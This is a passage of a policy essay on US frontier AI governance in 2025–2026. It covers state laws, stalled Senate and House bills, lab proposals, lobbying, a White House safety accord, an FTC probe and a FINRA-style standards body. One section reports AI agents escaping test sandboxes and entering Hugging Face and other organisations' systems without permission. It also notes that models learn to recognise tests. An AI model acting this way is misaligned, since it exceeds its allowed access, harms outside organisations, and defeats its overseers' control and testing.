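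The margin exaggerates the agreement, so it is weaker evidence of a legislature obeying the public than it looks. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted with the 99 after the collapse of a compromise that would have shortened it to five years. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* attributes the defeat to opposition inside the Republican Party. Even so, large technology companies and their investors lost a vote on a change they wanted, despite having the support of the White House.

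The idea of blocking state AI laws soon returned. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) but, unlike the 2025 clause, would offer federal rules in return.

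Two large states legislated on AI while Congress argued. California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, would have required developers to write safety protocols before they began training, build in a way to shut models down and submit to outside audits, according to a legislative committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state Board of Frontier Models. The legislature passed the bill over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

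A year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not ban unreasonably risky releases or create a board.

New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a clause against releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the sponsors agreed to bring the text closer to California's, and the final law omits the clause. New York does require faster incident reporting, within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days in ordinary cases. Illinois lawmakers passed a third measure, SB 315, in May 2026, which the Washington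 Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes as increasing transparency and accountability for the largest models.

These states have been more responsive than Congress, since they turned a widely shared wish for safeguards into law that courts can enforce. But in California and New York, the governors removed the provisions that would have let the public's representatives forbid a release. Both governors have to face voters, but both also had reason to fear that AI companies would invest elsewhere, which gives those companies the advantage Lindblom described.

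A California rule affects models that people use in Ohio, but Ohioans cannot vote for California's legislature. A federal law would better meet Dahl's criterion of inclusion, because more of the people it affects could vote for the legislators who pass it. This is the best democratic argument for federal preemption of state laws, but it holds only if Congress replaces the state rules it cancels with an adequate one.

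### What happened to the federal bills

By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Senator Warner's bills are the most useful to follow, because one of them reached the Senate floor.

In July, he introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act. Within 90 days of enactment, the secretary of commerce would have to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. The president nominates the secretary and the Senate confirms the choice, so a delegation chain would connect the board to voters. Developers would have to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency the model weights, the numbers that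 encode what a model has learned, at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* puts the minimum fine for failing to comply at $100,000 for each day the model stays available, or $36.5 million over a year.

King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that Warner's July bill would give the government a right to see a model but no right to approve or refuse it, or to make the developer fix problems found in testing. A company could submit a model on time and release it even after the agency told it the model was dangerous. The bill would still give officials information that companies now share only if they choose to. Existing policy is weaker, since Executive Order 14409 only invites companies to offer models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

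On September 24, Warner introduced another bill with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. His office referred to enforceable safety and security standards in its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner says AI safety can't wait* that the bill would require safety testing before new models are released. Schatz told an interviewer that Congress needed to set rules before something "horrifying" happened, according to Grube (2026) in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*.

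Five days later, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote, but it fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). On the same day, company executives signed an accord on AI at the White House. That month, an objection also stopped a kill-switch bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican.

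Cruz did the same to a fellow Republican the next day. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports, citing Politico, that he blocked Marsha Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. He chairs the Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's technology legislation, so he can also delay bills less publicly.

An objection to unanimous consent only stops the Senate from skipping its usual procedure, and does not defeat the bill. Warner's bill was five days old and had not had a committee hearing, so someone who supports strict rules for AI could reasonably want the Senate to debate the details first. The usual procedure is the more important obstacle, because the majority leader largely decides which bills come to the floor, and most bills then need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

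Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a mandatory testing program in the Department of Energy for developers whose AI systems cross a threshold of computing power (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September, they were still pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The leaders' power to decide whether a bill gets a vote is the kind of agenda control that worried Dahl. Voters cannot directly put such a bill on the Senate's agenda. They can only replace senators, who can choose another leader.

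A separate group of senators was negotiating a more ambitious bill. The draft would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). There was already a dispute over how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By September 29, it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

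The House has moved a little further, at least in proposed legislation. Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of their large draft into the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill would shorten the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and create a public registry of large developers. The bill would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies they audit.

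Another House bill, introduced by Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability in certain emergencies.

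These House bills also need floor time, and Speaker Mike Johnson offered none. At the White House on September 29, he promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the midterm elections on November 3. In early December, The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* reported that members were considering tighter chip controls in the annual defense bill. Such controls affect who can buy the chips but do not require American developers to test anything.

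### The agencies that developers want

AI companies disagree about how much power a public agency should have. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favoritism. Favoritism is a serious concern because an official who can block a release can also threaten a company that has displeased the president.

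In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposes that Congress give a permanent legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal body in the Department of Commerce that already tests models by agreement with their developers. Once CAISI had the necessary staff and skills, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. But its job would be to evaluate models and recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it was short of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

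OpenAI's proposal opens by stating that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, but it leaves the decision on each release with the company. It would require developers to publish the findings and explain how they responded, so the public could at least learn that a company had ignored a warning. Voters could then press Congress for a stricter law, but too late to affect the model in question. The provision on missed deadlines also gives opponents of testing a reason to keep CAISI's budget small.

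Meta rejects any review before release. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. He proposes that companies give the government technical staff and models that are still being trained. This could reveal a danger sooner than testing the finished model would. But a partly trained model may lack the abilities that make the finished one dangerous, and Meta's proposal does not mention external audits.

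| Proposal | Does a government or approved tester see the model before release? | Can the government stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Only if the company offers it | No |
| Warner's July bill | Yes, at least 21 days before | No |
| OpenAI | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, above a computing threshold | Yes, for four kinds of danger |
| Meta | Partly trained models, during training | No |

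Some companies that have proposed rules do not fit the pattern of an industry resisting control. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Microsoft suggested in 2023 that a new regulator should license both powerful models and the data centers used to train them. Google proposes that developers certify themselves to a new industry-funded organization.

The companies also disagree about preemption, so members of Congress have no single industry position to follow. OpenAI favors an approach it calls "reverse federalism," in which states try out rules on frontier safety, Congress adopts the best of them, and federal law then replaces the state laws on the same risks. Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, according to Pielemeier and colleagues.

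### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies must report what they spend lobbying the federal government. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Meta's total covers everything it lobbies on, including taxes and children's online safety, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI policy.

The sums in election campaigns are larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend without limit as long as it does not coordinate with candidates), said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports a single national framework in place of state rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. Meta has funded separate committees for state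 elections.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. That was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future raised in 2025. Amodei has since promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses. With Anthropic's funding, candidates on either side may be getting money from an AI developer or its investors. If rival companies finance both sides, the contest starts to resemble the elite competition that Robinson criticized, even when one of the companies is asking for more regulation.

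None of these figures shows that money changed a vote. Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, and Cruz has long opposed technology regulation. Money can also discourage people from proposing a bill at all. An attack on the sponsor of one state law could make legislators elsewhere less willing to sponsor another, and this effect would not appear in voting records. Gilens and Page had a large set of proposals to study and their findings were still disputed, whereas there are only a handful of proposals on frontier AI.

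### Blocked majority or unsettled opinion?

Austin argues that a few people in government have substituted their own preferences for the will of the people, and that AI companies and their regulators have every incentive to keep accelerating. There is considerable evidence for her view. Majorities of both parties say AI is moving too fast, and large majorities accept a slower pace in exchange for safety. Advocacy groups have organized and asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. Yet Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that the president remained opposed to regulation. The Speaker did not promise a bill, and a single senator blocked a quick vote.

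The alternative explanation is that the public has not yet settled on anything that Congress could pass. Most people began to think about frontier AI only recently, and the polls mostly record a general mood. Legislators who share that mood disagree about what to do. Their proposals include tests run by the Energy Department, access for the National Security Agency and private audits. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has her own framework for catastrophic risks and that a House Democrat wants to make it easier to sue developers. A bill associated with Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A voter who told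 a pollster that AI should be regulated immediately might support any of these proposals or none.

The two explanations are compatible. Disagreement over means explains why the Senate negotiators had no agreed text. It does not explain why leaders gave the existing bipartisan bills no vote, since a vote would normally show whether a majority exists. Obstruction explains that better. But veto points, the stages at which a person or group can stop a bill, also hurt the industry in 2025, when the moratorium failed. Congress has so far refused to hold the states back and failed to act in their place, so it seems more likely to be struggling to pass anything than to be controlled by AI companies.

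When Congress deadlocks over an old field such as aviation, existing safety rules stay in force. Frontier AI had almost no federal rules to begin with, so each year without a law leaves developers to decide what to release. The difficulty of passing laws often favored the middle class in Branham and colleagues' data, but on AI it works against most people, because they want the government to act.

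The pace of AI makes this worse, and Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act while the technology changes completely. Legislatures often wait for a disaster and then respond quite firmly, as Congress did with the Boeing 737 MAX. That kind of responsiveness may be tolerable when the disaster is a plane crash, but it is much less tolerable if the first serious failure of an AI system could be far larger, which is why Schatz wants rules in advance.

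A recorded vote would help show which explanation is closer to the truth. When Cruz objected to Warner's request, the other senators did not have to take a position, so a voter who wanted safety testing could blame Cruz but could not tell where senators from other states stood. If leaders allowed a vote on mandatory testing and it failed, voters would know which senators to vote out. If candidates won seats by campaigning on the issue and a later Congress still refused to hold a vote, it would be much harder to blame the delay on an undecided public.

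## The White House accord with six companies

On September 29, 2026, the day Senator Warner's testing bill stalled in the Senate, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short document at the White House. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia promised to put internal controls on frontier models and let outsiders audit them. No legislature voted on the document, but it is the closest thing the United States has to a federal policy on frontier AI safety.

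The text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the administration calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an executive order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In the accord's name, "super intelligence" therefore means AI in general, not systems far more capable than people.

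### Escaped agents and a call to slow down

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for trying out software, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). 杨 reports in *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度* that more than 1,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, took part in the break-in.

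Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident. According to Walker, by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents, some of which were not publicly known.

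On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had recently resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei wanted the leading labs to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from the US and other democratic governments. He also suggested an international "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves, though he thought this would be among the hardest things to negotiate. He thought slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

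OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk also said that development needed to slow down. Altman endorsed Amodei's pledge to admit outside evaluators, and said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption.

Any of these companies could have slowed down alone, but its rivals might not have followed. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Trump, who did not want the United States to lose its lead over China, opposed a slowdown and threatened companies that slowed down. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, he and several of his competitors signed an accord that does not limit the pace of AI development.

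### What the companies promised

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its clauses in detail.

Each company must have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, meaning whether they behave as their developers want. The controls apply during training and after release, and cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. Companies must also prevent their models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. This requirement is plainly a response to the summer's incidents.

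An internal team then checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them. Finally, the companies agree to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve.

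This is roughly how banks and large public companies check their accounts, and it has advantages. A team that must report to the board is harder for a product manager to overrule. An auditor may notice a fault that employees have stopped seeing.

But the auditor's task is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company requires a daily review of its test agents' network activity. An auditor can confirm that employees did the review every day for a year and give the company a clean report, even though an agent that broke out and copied itself elsewhere within an hour would still get away. The auditor does not assess whether a daily review is good enough, or whether the company should be running the test at all, unless the company asks.

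The accord also leaves open who may do the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define an auditor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may audit, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

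The accord sets no penalty for breaking its promises and names no one to enforce them. Government officials do not review the audits, and the companies do not have to publish the findings. The signatories wrote that the four layers of controls would give the public confidence in the technology, but the reports go to directors. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that "morally binding" was Trump's description. By contrast, California can seek penalties under SB 53.

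### The December deadlines and the task force

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the White House published a timetable it had agreed with the companies. The list of companies now included SpaceX, which owns xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the commitments.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
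| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the promises easier to check. By New Year's Day, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. But the timetable sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. They will also hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. That may just give the auditors time to prepare, but it also lets a company choose its auditor before anyone knows what the auditor will measure.

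A task force called the Super Intelligence Force represents the government. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported its creation on October 4, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who became the Pentagon's head of research; Scott Kupor, who came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, a backer of the super PAC Leading the Future; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

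### Antitrust law and the FTC investigation

The promise to meet regularly could cause antitrust trouble. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually let rivals write technical standards together, since common standards can help buyers. They are much more suspicious when rivals agree on how much to produce or when to sell. An agreement among the six companies to test every model for hacking ability would probably be legal. But if they agreed not to release a stronger model before next summer, a customer or a smaller competitor could accuse them of running a cartel.

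Some companies have therefore asked for an antitrust exemption. The accord does not include one, and Trump could not have created one by signing it, because Congress would have to change the law. Even if the administration promised not to sue, state attorneys general and private parties still could.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits. Walker also reports Ferguson's charge that AI firms want to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. He has a point, since an audit that costs a few million dollars is a trivial expense for Google but could bankrupt a startup. But most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so a joint slowdown might give them what they want. The companies would still make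 the decision, and they could speed up again without asking anyone unless Congress attached conditions to the exemption.

The day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation had begun before the Hugging Face incident and also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026). Ferguson was preparing civil investigative demands, which, like subpoenas, can compel executives to hand over documents and testify. The first reports did not identify every company or the conduct under investigation (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). The FTC has not found that anyone broke the law.

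The legal basis is a long-standing ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which sets no safety standard for AI models. For years the FTC has used the ban against companies that broke their published privacy promises, on the theory that a false promise deceives customers. By the same reasoning, a signatory that advertised an independent audit and never had one might face a deception case. The accord may therefore be slightly more enforceable than "morally binding" suggests, but only if the FTC chooses to bring a case.

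Ferguson attended the task force's meeting with the companies, where the December deadlines were set, and he also leads the FTC, which is investigating at least two of those companies. A company that wants to refuse a task force request has to consider the investigation, even if no official mentions it. Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the president, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so the companies may reasonably suspect that the White House has a say in how the investigation ends.

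No public evidence shows that officials have used the investigation as a bargaining tool. An FTC official told the New York Post that the agency was not asking the companies to stop or change anything, according to 杨. But no statute sets out what the task force may ask for or what a cooperative company may receive in return. Officials could use the investigation as leverage to get better safety testing or political favors, and the public would struggle to tell which. Amodei worried about favoritism under a licensing law, but such a law would at least give companies written criteria and a right to go to court.

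### Who sits above management

The accord relies on independent board committees, so it matters who chooses the boards. A director usually counts as independent if he or she does not work for the company and has no significant business with it, even if someone inside the company picked that director. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes through a special class of shares, so he can in effect choose the directors who are supposed to supervise him.

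Anthropic and OpenAI have added bodies that are meant to consider more than profit. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its few trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors, and hold special shares that let them elect a majority of the directors. Under the design Anthropic published, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could overrule the trustees by changing the trust's rules without their consent, but voters have no such power.

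The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them. The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors, and when OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, nearly all the same people sat on both boards. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have some hold over the Foundation because they can enforce charity law. Before allowing the restructuring, they obtained conditions, including that the Foundation's safety committee could halt a model's release. Voters elect both attorneys general, which gives the people of those two states a thin link to OpenAI that nobody else has.

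In Dahl's terms, both bodies are a mild form of guardianship. Their members may be wise and public-spirited, but the people affected by their decisions did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. Their power over management can also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was reinstated and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

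### The six questions

The president is the only party to the accord whom voters elected. Authority passes from voters through him to the task force, whose leaders hold posts that require Senate confirmation. The chain of delegation stops there, because the task force cannot give a company orders or remove a director or an auditor. Voters also have a weaker hold on the president than usual, because the Constitution bars Trump from a third term and they can punish only his political party.

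Bachrach and Baratz's argument about issues that never come up applies unusually well to the accord's agenda. The chief executives of leading labs had publicly called for a slower pace, and most of the public agreed, but the accord the executives signed two weeks later left the subject out. The accord also has no procedure for an outsider to raise it, and the companies will write the standards at their own meetings.

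On the day the accord was signed, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The accord will give employees who raise such warnings an internal team and a board committee to take them to, but no new protection against dismissal. California's whistleblower rules cover warnings of catastrophic risk, but not every warning that a control does not work.

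Most of what the public knows about the incidents came from journalists and the companies. The accord does not add to that knowledge, because the developers control what the auditor sees and can keep the report private. The FTC's demands and a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in look like more promising sources of independent information, since a company cannot lawfully ignore a valid demand or a court order for documents.

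The accord gives new groups no way to join. Six companies and the president signed it. No union, university, consumer group or state government did, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon.

It is less clear whether the accord responded to public preferences. It was probably somewhat responsive, in that public alarm over the summer made both sides want to be seen to act. But Walker observes that the rules resemble what the companies were already doing. On the pace of development, several developers had moved toward the public's position, while the elected president resisted. Including an elected official therefore does not guarantee that the outcome will follow voters' preferences, at least between elections.

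### For and against a voluntary accord

The best argument for the accord is its speed. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, and the companies signed ten weeks later, while the Senate could not agree to debate a bill. A voluntary standard is also easier to correct. If auditors find in March that a test no longer works because models have learned to recognize it, the companies can change the test in April, whereas an agency might need a year to amend a regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

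Companies do sometimes restrain themselves without a law. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests.

Supporters can also point out that the accord may lead to legislation. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations", and both Zuckerberg and Amodei described the accord as a start. There is a smaller precedent in California, which required labs to publish safety frameworks after several were already doing so voluntarily. But voluntary promises can also reduce the pressure for a law. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which does not suggest that he expects a bill to follow. In 2023, President Biden also obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies and then issued an executive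 order with some binding requirements. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Critics mainly object that the companies have too much control over the accord. The companies helped write the commitments, will hire and pay the auditors, and may leave whenever they like. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race among developers could reduce the risks. That claim is probably too strong, since an honest audit that finds a serious flaw could prevent harm whether or not the law required it. The objection is much stronger when following the auditor's advice would be expensive. A company facing a six-month delay could dispute the finding, narrow the next audit or hire another firm, and nobody outside would have the authority to stop it.

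### How a 2026 study scored earlier pledges

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six existing arrangements on six qualities drawn from political theory. Legitimacy means that those in charge publicly justify their decisions in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept. Accountability requires information about what the overseen party did, a forum where it must explain itself, and somebody who can impose consequences. Corrigibility means that outsiders can correct or halt an AI system. Non-domination means that affected people can effectively contest decisions. Subsidiarity means that the lowest capable level of authority does the job, and resilience means that the arrangement survives the failure of one part. Four of the six give a fair picture of the results.

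| | FDA rules for AI medical devices | EU AI Act | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary lab commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | adequate | strained | strained | failing |
| Accountability | strong | strained | adequate | failing |
| Corrigibility | strong | adequate | failing | strained |
| Non-domination | adequate | strained | strained | failing |
| Subsidiarity | adequate | adequate | adequate | strained |
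| Resilience | strained | adequate | strained | failing |

Rost published the ratings before the accord existed. They cover the 2023 White House commitments, pledges companies made at a summit in Seoul, and the labs' own safety policies. Rost invented the framework and was the only person to apply it. Rost calls checks by independent raters the most important next step.

Those checks would be useful because the ratings are open to dispute. The British institute fails on corrigibility because it cannot compel a company to change or delay a model. Nobody could compel the labs under their voluntary commitments either, but the commitments are rated "strained", which is milder, because labs can correct their own systems. Rost concedes that another reviewer could rate the commitments as failing too. The study also cannot show whether the commitments score badly because frontier models are hard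 to oversee or because the companies designed weak rules.

Applying the same questions to the accord would probably change one rating. Rost failed the earlier pledges on accountability partly because companies reported on themselves and no outsider verified what they said. A competent external audit would supply some of the missing information and might raise that rating to "strained", although the companies would still face no outside forum and no consequences. Legitimacy would be harder to improve. Rost objected that officials and executives negotiated the 2023 commitments without public deliberation or a vote in any legislature, and they negotiated the 2026 accord the same way.

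## An industry-funded standards body

The White House accord requires six companies to hire auditors, but it doesn't set standards for the audits or rules on who is fit to conduct them. During 2026, several people proposed that a permanent body funded by the AI industry set both. Most of them modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a body that an industry pays to write and enforce rules for its own members. Such bodies can work with or without a government supervisor. The early plans for AI included a supervisor, but later ones dropped it.

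### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation, but a brokerage firm must belong to it to trade securities and has no rival body to join, as Mark Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees fund its budget of about $1.3 billion, so it does not depend on Congress for money.

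FINRA writes the detailed rules on how brokers must treat customers, supervise employees and keep records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, has the final say over them. A major change needs the SEC's approval after a period of public comment, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar those who break the rules. They can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

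FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). A "public" governor is someone who has no material business relationship with a member firm. The board, not the public, appoints these governors, while member firms elect most of the industry ones. The chain of delegation from voters to FINRA is long but unbroken. Voters can influence FINRA only through the SEC, whose commissioners the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and through Congress, which can rewrite the law that gives FINRA its power.

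### FINRA's record

The clearest case of capture dates from the early 1990s, when FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar and earned the difference between their buying and selling prices. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, so the difference was at least 25 cents a share when it could have been 12.5 cents.

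The dealers' own regulator had not stopped this. Two academics found the problem by studying price data that the dealers did not control. The SEC, which could overrule the association, then investigated, formally censured it in 1996, and made it put more members of the public on its board. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors.

Bernard Madoff's fraud is weaker evidence against self-regulation. Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a member firm and stole billions of dollars from investors before he was arrested in 2008. But the SEC had received detailed complaints about him for years and missed the fraud too, so a purely public regulator might have done no better. FINRA created an office for whistleblowers after his arrest.

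*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, examined more ordinary misconduct and found that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of it. Roughly half of the offenders lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Some of these records are settled customer complaints, which do not prove wrongdoing. Still, past offenders were several times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct, which suggests that FINRA lets too many of them stay. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' records, whereas no AI company has to publish records of its safety staff or its failed tests.

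Public governors do not fully solve the problem of capture. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) mentions a concern about "composition drift", in which public governors' outside interests change and their board's priorities move away from the public's. Someone may join a board with no ties to the industry and acquire some later. Thomas notes that the SEC has repeatedly concluded that FINRA's expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh such weaknesses. But the SEC is not a neutral judge, because it would have to do much of FINRA's work if it concluded otherwise.

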